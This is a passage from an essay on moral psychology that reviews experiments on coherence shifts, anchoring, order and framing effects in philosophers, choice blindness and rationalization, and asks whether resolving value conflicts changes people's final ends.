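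The discovery account explains the reactions to the peace deals poorly. If the settlers had merely overstated the value of the land, a large payment should have persuaded some of them, but it made them angrier. These results make more sense if people are applying a real moral distinction. Selling a homeland differs from giving up part of it for peace with an adversary who acknowledges what it means to you, even if the borders end up the same. Letting a boy die so that the staff can have higher salaries also differs from letting him die because another boy got the liver. On this account, what looked like frame dependence is mostly a reasonable response to a difference in the choices. The liberals who declined to dispute the insurance figures fit this account too, since they stated their moral objection and did not look for a more convenient one.

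The distinction can be real and still be abused. Nearly any sum of money could save a life somewhere, so Robert can always present a budget decision as a tragic one. Whether he is entitled to depends on what the hospital will actually do with the million dollars. A person who only wants to feel better might avoid finding out, though anyone who cares about the distinction would want to know.

That second person is protecting his standing, either with others or in his own eyes. Cleansing, the wedding purchases and the belief that painful choices can always be avoided all suggest this. Admitting a conflict can also hurt a person's standing with others. In the research that Bet On It summarizes, Tetlock had students judge politicians who argued about abortion. The more a politician acknowledged that the trade-off was complex, the less his own side trusted him, and the other side gave him little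 credit. Only people who were deeply ambivalent themselves liked him better. A politician who notices this will learn to deny that there is any trade-off, and ordinary people may learn the same from their friends.

Explaining all of this as concern for appearances would be too cynical. The participants in these studies answered questionnaires, usually with no audience of fellow believers, and Tetlock and colleagues regard the outrage as sincere. They predicted that people would show more outrage when answering to their own community, but had not tested this. Observers also cared a great deal about whether Johnny lived, which would be odd if they cared only about appearances.

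No single account explains all the results, and people may do all three things at once, but none requires a change in final ends. Someone who discovers a limit to her value changes her view of herself, someone who applies a distinction changes her view of the choice, and someone who protects her standing may change only what she says. So premise 1 is too strong if it means that resolving these conflicts normally puts pressure on what people want for its own sake. The evidence supports the weaker claim that coherence pressure often changes how people describe a choice and what they decide, sometimes changes the rules they profess, and might change their ends if a compromise lasts long enough, as perhaps it did for Ben-Gurion.

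People who keep their ends intact by redescribing a choice do not show where an agent would arrive if it revised those ends, which weakens the argument against convergence. The experiments also do not support Petersen's view that people make progress in working out what they want, because many participants who found an exception to their own principle kept both the principle and the exception.

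## Whether order and arbitrary starting points change the result

Robert made different decisions in the two imaginary weeks because he met the same cases in a different order. The experiments on sacred values can't show whether real people behave like this, because the participants usually faced different choices. Other researchers have kept the choice the same and changed what came before it. Some have also asked people to judge each argument before they had a conclusion to defend.

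### How arguments come to agree with a verdict

As people reach a conclusion, they often change their ratings of the arguments or values on each side to fit it. Psychologists call this a coherence shift. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, measured it with an invented libel case. Jack Smith, a shareholder in the software company Quest, posts a gloomy message about the company on an investors' bulletin board. The share price collapses and Quest goes bankrupt, although it was secretly developing a product that might have saved it. Quest sues Smith.

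The two sides dispute whether the message was well founded, whether the message or bad management ruined the company, whether Smith acted out of spite, and whether he broke a company rule about warning the managers first. They also dispute whether the law should regulate speech on the internet, and whether the internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it does not.

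The 54 students in the first experiment first rated similar claims before they had heard of Quest. A few minutes later they read the case, gave a verdict as if they were the judge, and rated the arguments again. Holyoak and Simon turned the ratings into scores from −5 (most favorable to Smith) to 5 (most favorable to Quest). They set aside six students who changed sides partway through. Of the other 48, 26 found for Quest and 22 for Smith. The two groups' average scores began close together, at 0.37 and −0.20, and finished at 1.42 and −1.56. The case was evidently hard, since the students split almost evenly, yet three quarters of them chose one of the top two levels of confidence in their verdict.

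Opinions on unrelated points also became correlated. The six points and the verdict make 21 pairs. At first only two showed a significant positive correlation, but afterwards 20 did. Before reading the case, students thought the internet was mildly similar to both a newspaper and a telephone system. Afterwards, those who found for Quest accepted the newspaper comparison and rejected the telephone one, while those who found for Smith did the opposite.

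Some of this could be ordinary reasoning. The students had learned the facts in the meantime, and if they weighed the arguments before voting, those who reached different verdicts would rate the arguments differently anyway. A later experiment is better evidence, because Holyoak and Simon influenced the verdict themselves. They gave 64 students the same case with one of two histories for Smith, who had either made constructive criticisms of other companies or libeled and harmed them. Of the students who read about the bad Smith, 78 percent found for Quest, compared with 28 percent of those who read about the good one. Smith's past bears on his motives, but students who read about the bad Smith also became more convinced that his message was unfounded, that it caused the collapse and that he had broken the company rule. Their views on free speech and on the newspaper comparison moved the same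 way, but not by enough to rule out chance. So there is good evidence that the shift spreads between loosely related arguments, but weaker evidence that Smith's character can change people's views about free speech or the internet.

In one of Baron and Leshner's experiments, finding an exception to one absolute rule did not lead people to look for exceptions to others. In the libel case, the pressure toward coherence had wider effects, probably because all the arguments bore on a single verdict. It also affected a second case, about employees' bonuses, in which the newspaper and telephone comparisons came up again. Students' opinions of these comparisons in the two cases had a correlation of 0.45, though Smith's character did not significantly change the second verdict.

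The first experiment also gives a small hint that the starting point affects the result. Of the opinions students held beforehand, only their view on whether the law should regulate the internet predicted their verdict. Students who later sided with Quest averaged 1.96 on that question, and those who later sided with Smith averaged −1.09. Holyoak and Simon suggest that this difference may have led to the others. If so, people who disagreed about one policy ended up with two opposed and fairly coherent sets of opinions, much as the formal measure of coherence allowed Robert two equally good solutions. But these were opinions about a lawsuit, and a student could change all of them without wanting anything new.

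### Shifts before a decision, or without one

Leon Festinger, who proposed the theory of cognitive dissonance in 1957, thought people start to justify a choice only after committing to it. If he was right, someone could avoid the problem by thinking carefully before deciding. Simon, Pham and colleagues tested this with the same libel case in *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making* (2001). They measured students' opinions before the students knew of the case, after they had read it, and after the verdict.

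In the first experiment, 50 students knew they would have to judge the case but were told to wait for another judge's ruling. Half of them rated the arguments before being asked which way they leaned. In the second, 125 students thought they were taking a memory test. In the third, 166 students expected to judge the case, hear more about it from another student, or explain it to another student. The table shows the difference in average score between students who later found for Quest and those who later found for Smith.

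| What the students expected to do | Before the case | After reading it | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the case, but not yet | 0.80 | 2.23 | 2.55 |
| Memorize it | 0.77 | 2.18 | 2.67 |
| Judge it, hear more, or explain it | 0.32 | 2.03 | 2.50 |

Most of the gap opened before the verdict in all three experiments, and the task students were given had no detectable effect on it. Another 25 students rated the claims twice without reading any case, and their opinions did not become more coherent. People who read about a quarrel may take sides whether or not anyone asks them to, so students who had not given a verdict may still have decided unofficially. Even so, the students' reasons and conclusion seem to have formed together, and delaying the decision would not have separated them. This doesn't fit well with rationalization in the usual sense, where the choice comes first and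 the reasons follow.

The same thing happens with preferences. Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, asked people to choose between two job offers and measured how much they liked each feature before, during and after the choice. People came to like the chosen job's features more than they had at first, and the other job's features less. One decisive feature was enough to shift their ratings of all the others, but the ratings also shifted when no feature was decisive. A person who takes the job with the short commute may really come to mind commuting more. But she probably wants a short commute for the sake of something else, such as time with her children.

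Liu, Wojcik and Ditto argue that moral opinions are subject to the same pressure, and that people usually start from a gut reaction and then find principles to support it. Psychologists have also extended the account of the libel case to conflicts between rights and duties, mainly by reinterpreting other people's experiments. None of this work follows people long enough to show whether they arrive at different final ends.

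### Prices that begin with an arbitrary number

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products. Each student first said whether they would buy each product at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase, so the students had a reason to answer honestly. Students whose digits were in the lowest fifth offered $16 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the highest fifth offered $56. Although the students had little idea what the keyboard or a cordless trackball was worth, more than 95 percent of them valued the keyboard more.

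Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness. On their account, people begin with a wide range of acceptable prices, and an irrelevant number can determine where in that range their first answer falls. Later answers have to fit the first. Someone who has agreed to pay $25 for an ordinary bottle of wine will agree to pay more for a rare one. If she remembers all her earlier choices and takes care to be consistent, her preferences will never be circular, but the consistency comes from her memory and doesn't show that she had definite preferences to begin with.

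To rule out a lack of information as the explanation, the researchers used a product that anyone can sample completely, a high-pitched scream played through headphones. They played it to 132 people at MIT for 30 seconds, then asked some whether, hypothetically, they would listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for sounds of different lengths, and a computer drew a price at random. Anyone who had asked for less than the computer's price heard the sound and received that price. The 10-cent group asked for about 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for about 60. Both groups sensibly wanted more money for longer sounds, but their prices did not converge over nine rounds.

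Two of the other experiments show path dependence. In one, 90 students priced sounds of 100, 300 and 600 seconds, starting with either the shortest or the longest. Those who had just priced the short sound asked for $5.56 to hear the 300-second one, while those who had just priced the long sound asked for $3.65. In another, 44 students heard three different unpleasant sounds and considered hypothetical payments of 10, 50 and 90 cents, either in that order or in reverse. By the third sound, everyone had considered the same three amounts, but students who started with 10 cents asked for 45 cents and those who started with 90 asked for 63. If they had treated the amounts as information about a fair price, the order should not have mattered.

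In an auction, groups of six to eight students bid against one another for the chance to be paid to listen to sounds, after considering a hypothetical payment of either 10 cents or a dollar. The bids within each group drew closer together, but around a level suggested by that first number. Winners received an average of 8 cents a sound in the 10-cent groups and 59 cents in the dollar groups. This is a small-scale example of Hubin's worry that people may come to agree only because they influence one another. An observer who saw only one group would have seen valuations converge, but not that the level depended on the first number.

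The effect is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the experiment with the scream and found a weaker, statistically insignificant effect. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies of how arbitrary numbers affect prices and estimated a moderate average effect, with large differences between studies. Arbitrary numbers do seem to influence prices, but they can't be expected to triple them every time.

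It is also unclear whether the price people put on a strange noise reflects their final ends. Everyone in these experiments wanted to avoid the noise and wanted the money, presumably for the things it buys. After one of the pricing experiments, Ariely and colleagues asked people to rank the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds or dropping an ice cream, and the arbitrary number had no detectable effect on the ranking. In another experiment, they tightened a vise on people's fingers and asked whether they would rather have 30 more seconds of the vise or of the noise. The arbitrary number again made no significant difference, although 44 people are too few to rule out a small one. The number seems to have changed the price people put on the noise without changing how much they disliked it.

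In an experiment without money, Ariely and colleagues asked 59 people in Berkeley whether they would prefer a drink of Gatorade mixed with vinegar or some minutes of the sound, and then found the longest sound each person would accept to avoid the drink. People whose first question mentioned one minute would listen for 82 seconds on average, and those whose first question mentioned three minutes would listen for 162. Most people dislike both a foul taste and a screeching noise for their own sake, so the number in the first question changed the rate at which they traded one final end against another. Such rates matter when ends conflict, as they did in the Raiffas' choice between Harvard and Columbia.

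A defender of convergence can reply that nobody has deep convictions about vinegar. Where people do have deep convictions, an arbitrary number probably has less effect. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011), in *Preference change through choice*, accept that no psychological trick will shift people's preference when the choice is "Cake or Death?", an example they borrow from the comedian Eddie Izzard. But in many real conflicts between values, people have stronger convictions than they do about vinegar and face a less obvious choice than cake or death. Robert is sure that Johnny's life and good equipment both matter, and he may have no idea how much of one to give up for the other.

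### The order of moral cases

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman describe an experiment similar to Robert's two weeks, with professional philosophers as participants. They used cases that most philosophers know well. In "Switch", a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it to a side track where it will kill one. In "Push", the only way to stop the boxcar is to push a person into its path. Most people object more to pushing the person than to diverting the boxcar.

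The order of the cases matters because people tend to keep their view of Push and adjust their view of Switch. Someone who has just condemned pushing will often condemn flipping the switch too, but someone who has just approved of flipping the switch usually doesn't approve of pushing. Schwitzgebel (2015) reports that 73 percent of philosophers gave the two cases the same rating if they saw Push first, and 54 percent if they saw Switch first. Academics in other subjects and people outside universities showed effects of about the same size.

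At the end of their experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about general principles. The doctrine of the double effect holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good result than as a side effect of bringing it about, and is the traditional reason for treating Push as worse than Switch. Schwitzgebel (2012) reports in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* that 62 percent of the philosophers who had seen Switch first accepted the doctrine, compared with 46 percent of those who had seen Push first. The experiment also included cases of moral luck, such as two equally drunk drivers of whom only one kills somebody. When the order of both kinds of case encouraged people to draw distinctions, 70 percent of philosophers accepted the double effect doctrine, compared with 28 percent when the order of both discouraged it. Among those with a PhD and a specialization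 or competence in ethics, the figures were 62 and 29 percent.

This looks very much like path dependence. The order of the cases was random, so the groups should have started with similar views, and all the philosophers had read the same cases by the time they reached the questions about principles. The order affected their judgments of particular cases and also their views on a principle, which could guide many later decisions.

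The order of the cases affected some principles but not others. Among philosophers, it influenced views on the double effect doctrine and a principle about moral luck, but not on the principle that harming someone is worse than letting harm happen. Among non-philosophers, it influenced only views on the harming principle. Schwitzgebel suspects that many non-philosophers did not see how the double effect doctrine related to the boxcars, and so did not adjust it to match. If so, philosophers changed their principles because they were better at noticing what would be coherent. But this does not explain why non-philosophers adjusted the harming principle, and Schwitzgebel calls the results for that principle messy.

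### What expertise and reflection changed

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, then tried to eliminate the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides, other versions of each case, and other ways of describing it. This half also had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds for the first boxcar case, compared with 49.

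The order of the cases still mattered. Among people who saw Push first, 45 percent rated Push and Switch the same, compared with 24 percent of those who saw Switch first. The researchers also wrote a version called "Drop", in which the agent uses a lever to drop someone into the boxcar's path, so the agent still kills as a means of saving others but doesn't have to touch the victim. When Drop came first, 70 percent rated it the same as Switch, compared with 46 percent when Switch came first. Reflection made people more likely to distinguish the cases, but it did not reduce the influence of their order. That influence was no smaller among philosophers, or among people who knew the cases, considered themselves experts on them, or said they already had a stable opinion.

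The same participants also chose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 800 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Some read how many people would be saved and others read how many would die, but the outcomes were the same. Among philosophers, 79 percent chose the gamble when they read about deaths, and 32 percent when they read about lives saved. For other academics, the figures were 83 and 43 percent.

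Both groups faced the same choice, so this is frame dependence in the strict sense, which was missing from the studies of taboo trades. One objection is that "200 people will be saved" might naturally mean at least 200, in which case the two descriptions are not quite equivalent. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts on this kind of problem would know which meaning the researchers intended, yet the wording influenced them just as much. Still, the philosophers wanted to save lives under both descriptions. The wording changed how much risk they would accept to do so, but it does not seem to have changed that end.

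Horvath and Wiegmann's results in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* are slightly more favorable to philosophers. They tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. Philosophers were again affected by a problem of the "saved or die" kind, but none of the other four framings had a clearly significant effect on them. Laypeople were also more willing to divert a shark from five swimmers toward a fisherman when the question mentioned saving the five instead of killing the fisherman, while philosophers were not significantly affected. But the overall difference between the two groups could have been due to chance.

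The 2015 results were much less clear about principles. Among philosophers, 59 percent accepted the double effect doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62 percent after seeing Push or Drop first, so the earlier effect did not reappear. Only 66 of them were in conditions close to those of the first experiment and did not know of the earlier research, too few to show that the earlier result was wrong. Schwitzgebel and Cushman did find that philosophers who had seen Drop were more likely than those who had seen Push to say that harming someone face to face is morally better than harming them impersonally (32 percent, against 22). Which cases philosophers read may therefore influence their principles, but this comparison varied the cases and not their order. The evidence for path dependence in moral principles currently comes largely from the 2012 experiment.

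Philosophers have objected to these studies on other grounds. Schwitzgebel discusses Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood's point that people who judge the second case differently after reading the first may have learned something from it. That would be reasonable for a newcomer, but an ethics professor who has already read many runaway-boxcar cases is unlikely to learn much from another. Regina Rini finds it puzzling that experts gave fresh answers. If someone asked Peter Singer whether we must help the distant poor, she says, he would remember what he has been saying for forty years. She suspects that many participants had never settled on an answer, and that calling one's opinion "stable" in a questionnaire doesn't show that it is. Kauppinen's *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?* defends the standard method of ethics against these findings and argues that they rest on a mistaken view of what expertise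 with thought experiments requires.

Given these objections, the experiments support premise 3 only for trained people who think about a case for a minute or two. Reflective equilibrium takes much longer and includes comparing earlier judgments with later ones. Nobody asked the philosophers to do that, or told them that the order had probably influenced them. Telling them might help, but Schwitzgebel points out that it might also make them more anxious to be consistent and so strengthen the order effect. More thought could also do harm. Münch notes, in a 2026 conference abstract, that one model of decision making predicts larger coherence shifts when people deliberate more, though it is still unclear what actually changes their size.

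### Defending opinions people never held

People will also rationalize an opinion that someone else has given them. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) had people fill in a paper survey of moral opinions, used a conjuring trick to reverse two of their answers, and then asked them to explain the answers. Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69 percent missed at least one. Many gave coherent arguments for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes before, an effect psychologists call choice blindness.

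This result is alarming, but it came from participants' false belief about their own opinions, not from start, path or frame dependence. Even a strong supporter of convergence would expect false beliefs to lead people astray. A later finding from a similar experiment on political attitudes is more relevant. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), the psychologist Thomas Strandberg and colleagues asked people about the same issues again a week later. Their attitudes had moved toward the false answers, and considerably further if the researchers had asked them to give arguments for those answers.

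Dissonance research points in a similar direction. In a standard experiment, people write an essay against their own opinion, and only some of them feel free to refuse. According to the theory, those who feel free should change their opinions more, because they cannot blame anyone else for what they wrote. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis et al., 2024) tested this with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. Feeling free to refuse made no significant difference, but people who wrote against their own opinion did move toward the essay's position, compared with people who wrote about something neutral.

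So arguing for a position may change people's minds more than any discomfort about having chosen to argue for it. This would be a problem for the claim that more reasoning brings people closer to the right ends. A person who argues for whatever position she happens to be in may become more attached to it, even if her arguments are good. Whether such reasoning can still be useful is a separate question, and Cushman himself has defended rationalization.

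In the usual experiment on how choosing affects preferences, people rate several things, choose between two of them, and rate them again. The chosen one's rating usually rises relative to the other's. Lee and Holyoak (2024) call this finding highly robust and treat it as a kind of coherence shift. But part of the rise may be an illusion. Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that ratings are imprecise and a choice gives further evidence of what someone prefers. If I rate two shirts equally and then pick the green one, I probably liked it slightly better all along, and my second rating may simply be more accurate.

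### Shifts that fade and changes that last

Many of these changes are short-lived. *The Elasticity of Preferences* describes experiments in which people made the same kind of choice twice, six to eight weeks apart. Each time, their preferences shifted to support whichever option they picked, but between the two choices they went back almost to where they had been. These people seem to have had fairly stable preferences that shifted only for as long as they needed to feel confident in a decision. Measuring them only on the day of the decision would have made it look as if their values had changed.

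Such people give little support to the argument against convergence. If their ends return to the same place after every decision, deciding has not led them to a new coherent set of ends or brought them closer to shared ones. Some shifts last, though. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* (2012) reports research in which preferences still favored people's earlier choices three years later, and the change in political attitudes lasted at least a week.

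The order effects in philosophers are probably temporary too. Schwitzgebel agrees with his critics that reading two cases in a questionnaire is unlikely to change a philosopher's beliefs permanently. He thinks that philosophers' opinions are unstable and that different influences may shift them back and forth from day to day. That instability is a problem for anyone who wants to build a theory on those opinions. But path dependence would defeat the Humean view only if the difference caused by order remained after someone had reconsidered the cases, and unstable opinions don't show that it would.

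Lasting path dependence could arise if a whole profession met the cases in the same order. The philosopher Michael Otsuka made a suggestion of this kind in a 2008 article, which he quotes in a comment on Schwitzgebel's post. Most moral philosophers think it permissible to divert a trolley onto a track that loops back toward the five, even though the trolley will stop only because it hits the one person on the loop. They first met this case alongside the ordinary Switch case. When Otsuka showed his students a case like Push and then a looping case of his own, most of those who voted thought it wrong to divert the trolley. He suggests that the profession might have agreed on a different answer if the cases had appeared in another order. Schwitzgebel and Cushman took a preliminary look at published papers and saw no strong relationship between the order in which authors present the cases and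 the views they defend, but that does not test what would have happened if the whole debate had begun differently.

Schwitzgebel guesses that philosophers who have published several articles on trolley problems, such as Frances Kamm, would not be swayed by the order of two cases. He is probably right, and if so, long enough reflection stops order from affecting a person's judgments. But convergence also requires different people to agree. Kamm and Singer could each answer consistently over time, whatever the order of the questions, and still disagree about when it is permissible to kill one person to save five.

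## Whether conflict resolution can respond to good reasons

The philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments thought longer about each case, but nobody showed them two of their own answers together and let them reconsider. Premise 3, that skill and reflection do not stop people's answers from depending on order and wording, is harder to defend if people correct themselves when they get that chance. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) reports an online experiment in which 1,313 people judged five pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent. In 62 percent of the pairs, people answered the two cases differently. They then judged the cases again. Among the pairs they had answered inconsistently, their second answers were closer together in 63 percent and identical in 46 percent.

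One group saw the cases one at a time again, and another saw both cases of a pair on one screen. A third group also saw both together, but first reviewed their earlier answers and said whether these were consistent. Each score in the table is the sum of the gaps between paired answers and can range from 0 to 25.

| How people saw the cases again | Inconsistency before | Inconsistency after | Inconsistent pairs fully resolved |
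|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 5.11 | 3.68 | 38% |
| Both together | 5.10 | 2.98 | 52% |
| Both together, after checking their own answers | 5.26 | 2.82 | 51% |

Seeing both cases together helped, but the extra check made no clear difference. If people had answered carelessly both times, the average score would have stayed about the same. So people seem to dislike treating equivalent cases differently, and a few minutes are enough for them to become more consistent. But they left 30 percent of the inconsistent pairs unchanged, including some they had openly recognized as inconsistent.

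These results count against premise 3 for order and wording. In *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, Kumar and May (2019) give a more general reason to doubt the premise. They think that sweeping attempts to discredit moral beliefs by pointing to influences such as framing face a dilemma, because either the influence is not a main basis for the belief or it does not make the belief unjustified. For example, the order of two boxcar cases may slightly change an opinion that is based mostly on better grounds.

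Becoming consistent does not necessarily bring people to the same answers. Two people with the same conflict between beliefs can each give up the belief the other keeps, and both would bring their inconsistency score down to zero. To find out whether people respond to reasons, we need to know which belief they give up.

### A principle that gave way to a case

Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, tested a moral principle against a case that conflicts with it. Most people strongly agree that in life-or-death situations one should take "whatever means necessary to save the most lives", but most also think it wrong to cut up one patient and use the organs to save five others. One morning, 195 people judged a series of short stories online. The last story was the organ case for some and a story with no moral content for others. Everyone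 then rated several statements, including the principle, by moving a slider. The slider had no numbers on it, so that people would find it hard to remember and repeat their answers later.

People who had just judged the organ case agreed less with the principle than the other group did. Among those who came back that evening, the gap between the groups was about 0.8 standard deviations in the morning and 0.6 about six hours later. Psychologists consider gaps of this size medium to large. Only 67 people came back, but their first ratings did not differ reliably from those of people who dropped out.

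A second experiment began with 373 people and ended with 117. It repeated the first result and added two groups who did not see the principle until the evening. If we pick at random one person who had read the organ case and one who had not, the one who had not agreed more with the principle about 80 percent of the time among people asked in both the morning and the evening, and 67 percent of the time among people asked only in the evening. Chance would give 50 percent. So people seem to have lowered their opinion of the principle without being asked about it.

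In Horne and colleagues' study, participants held to their judgment about the case, and their belief in the general principle weakened. Most of Baron and Leshner's students, by contrast, kept their absolute rules even after thinking of an exception. This may be because they had already stated the rule to an interviewer and would have had to take it back. Horne and colleagues didn't ask participants about the principle beforehand, so nobody had to retract anything, and the evidence that anyone changed their mind comes from comparing groups.

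If a rule requires a surgeon to kill a patient, that is a good reason to doubt the rule. The experiment is therefore better evidence of people responding to reasons than anything in the studies of anchoring or choice blindness. But a committed utilitarian would say that these people gave up the wrong belief, and she could approve of the surgeon and be just as consistent. Horne and colleagues also admit that some participants may not have read "whatever means necessary" as including murder. Those people had a sensible reason to change their rating when they learned what the sentence committed them to, but what they wanted may not have changed.

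Horne and colleagues expect a different result for convictions that people hold very strongly, especially ones they have defended in public. Someone with such a conviction might deny that the principle applies to the case at all. Robert does this when he decides that a million dollars of equipment really represents other patients' lives.

### Treating like cases alike

We might be able to use an account of moral reasoning by the philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar to tell when a move like Robert's is legitimate. They illustrate it with a true story from the Second World War, which Paulo (2019) retells in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*. Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter on the run from the Nazis, collapsed at a family's door, snow-blind and close to death. The family began to nurse him. The mother admired him, but she knew the Nazis would kill them all if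 they found him there, and she reluctantly said the family had to give him up. Her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he turned up at their door. She found the thought of anyone surrendering Marius repulsive, could see no difference that mattered between him and Jan, and changed her mind. The family risked their lives to help Jan escape.

Campbell and Kumar call this moral consistency reasoning. A person first responds quickly and intuitively to two cases. Thinking more slowly, she then notices that the cases look alike although her responses differ, and she proposes a difference between the cases that might explain this. If, when she checks it against her intuitions, the difference doesn't seem morally relevant to her, she feels the inconsistency and wants to resolve it. She can then revise whichever response seems less defensible, or propose another difference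 and test it on a new case.

In his best-known argument, Peter Singer points out that most people think they must save a child drowning in a nearby pond even if it ruins their clothes, but many think they may spend money on luxuries that could have fed a starving child abroad. Someone might reply that the starving child is far away, but on reflection few people think distance matters in itself. Another possible reply is that many others could help the starving child. Singer answers it by imagining idle bystanders at the pond, and the duty to wade in seems just as strong.

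This method limits redescription in a way that the formal measure of coherence did not. In that model, Robert could remove any link he liked and score 12 out of 12. Campbell and Kumar would ask him whether he applies the new description elsewhere. If he says that the rule against trading lives for money doesn't apply when the money would help other patients, he should say the same when the sick child is his own. If he can't, the new description is probably an excuse.

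Whether a difference is relevant depends, in the end, on how the person responds to further cases. Paulo points out that Marius's question troubled his mother because she saw Jan as a fellow Norwegian, as "one of us". Someone who saw him as an outsider might have felt no inconsistency. The mother was wrong to think of handing Jan over if her maxim is "help those who are in danger", but she may have been right if it is "protect your family". Paulo adds that people can also ask whether it is right to treat Jan as an outsider, and reason about that in the same way. But they will answer this question, too, from their own responses, and a family that really puts kinship above everything could be consistent in every new case and still send for the Germans.

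The mother could have agreed that the cases were alike and resolved the conflict the other way. Campbell imagines her replying that, despite her love for Marius, the family in Oslo would have to give him up. She would have been perfectly consistent. She changed her view of Jan instead because she was far surer about Marius. Most readers will be glad she did, and will think she came to see something true about Jan. The method doesn't guarantee such a result, because it works from whatever the person is surest of.

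Moral consistency reasoning also covers fewer conflicts than its defenders sometimes suggest. Paulo gives the example of a student who asked Jean-Paul Sartre whether to stay with his mother in occupied Paris or leave to fight with the Free French. The student was right about both duties but could not perform both. He had not responded differently to two similar cases, so comparing his choice with other cases would not have shown that one of his attitudes was a mistake. The same is true of tragic trade-offs, and of Robert's problem if he wants both to stand by Johnny and to help as many patients as possible. The method therefore helps least with conflicts between final ends, which are the conflicts that matter most to the case for convergence.

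It is also unclear how often people reason in this way. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, found that the three papers Campbell and Kumar cite to show that such reasoning changes minds are all studies of order effects, two of them by Schwitzgebel and Cushman. Campbell and Kumar suggest that people who condemn pushing a person in front of the boxcar (Push) and then condemn flipping the switch (Switch) are treating like cases alike. Rehren and Blunden reply that other explanations fit as well and that the effects are small. In the 2012 experiment, seeing Push first moved the average rating of Switch by half a point on a seven-point scale.

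If Campbell and Kumar are right about these experiments, the results support both sides, because a change of mind can be a response to a reason and still depend on which case came up first.

### Whether invented reasons can be good ones

*Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020) disagrees with the original argument, which treats rationalization as a way of becoming consistent without learning anything. In Cushman's account, a person acts, makes up the beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational, and then adopts them. He accepts that this looks absurd. For example, people think a horse is more likely to win once they have bet on it, although the bet doesn't change the horse's chances. If reason and error were the only sources of behavior, rationalization could only spread the errors.

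But people also act from instinct, habit and social norms, and Cushman argues that these carry useful information. Natural selection shaped instincts, reward shaped habits, and cultural evolution shaped norms. Suppose a woman recoils from a snake by instinct, without knowing that some snakes are venomous. If she then explains her reaction by supposing that snakes are dangerous, she has invented a reason she didn't have when she recoiled, but the belief is true. She can use it to warn her children or plan a different route home.

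Cushman gives a similar example from Fiji, where custom forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain kinds of seafood. Most of these kinds are toxic and especially risky for babies, but the women who follow the custom mostly do so because it is the custom. A mother who explains her avoidance by concluding that the food must be dangerous can then work out that she shouldn't give it to a sick relative. Cushman calls such explanations a useful fiction, because the belief did not cause the act but does improve later decisions. To be useful, an explanation also has to fit what the person already knows. A woman who is afraid of snakes can't explain her fear by supposing that they carry crossbows, because she knows too much about animals to believe it.

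This suggests a kinder view of the people who still opposed markets in organs after Tetlock had answered their complaints. They may have been defending a norm whose purpose they could not explain. A society that refuses to sell certain things may avoid harms that no questionnaire covers. A person who feels disgust at the sale and then looks for a reason may find a real one, or she may find a bad reason for a norm that is no longer useful.

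Cushman and his critics mainly disagree about how often people find the real reason. *Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020) objects that he goes much too far in claiming that rationalization is mostly right on average, because its value depends on the domain and it is unlikely to help in many important ones. This seems right, since evolution had a long time to shape how people respond to snakes but no time to shape how they respond to liver transplants or hospital budgets. Cushman's theory also implies that people who rationalize more should make better plans afterwards, and he offers little direct evidence that they do.

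Rationalization can also benefit the person doing it in ways unrelated to truth. *Moral Reasoning and Emotion* (May and Kumar 2018) describes experiments by the psychologist Daniel Batson in which people could give a reward to themselves or to a stranger, and could flip a coin in private to decide. About 90 percent of those who flipped the coin got the reward, when a fair coin would have given it to about half. Those who ignored the result rated their decision as more moral than people who had simply taken the reward rated theirs, though they had learned nothing from their behavior to support this. Inventing reasons may also make people more predictable, and so more attractive as partners, whether or not the reasons are good.

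Cushman claims only that rationalization is beneficial on average, and he accepts that people also rationalize to impress others. In his reply to the commentaries, he distinguished more sharply between ordinary motivated reasoning and the process he means, which moves information from one part of the mind to another. He also welcomed the suggestion that its social benefits matter at least as much as its benefits to the individual. The reply makes the theory narrower and more plausible. Observers will often struggle to tell which of the two processes is at work in someone like Robert.

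Even where Cushman is right, it does not follow that people find reasons for particular final ends. Instinct, habit and planning can inform one another, he says, because they all ultimately serve biological fitness. A belief that comes from an instinct can also be tested for truth, since snakes either are venomous or are not, but his theory has no such test for desires. He suggests that the woman might come to want to be far from snakes, and he calls this desire useful because people who have it tend to survive. But the fact that a desire helps people survive does not give them a reason to want its object for its own sake. Norms raise the same difficulty because they differ between communities. A woman raised among people who despise their neighbors could extract from her own behavior a desire to keep the neighbors down, and that desire might serve her community well.

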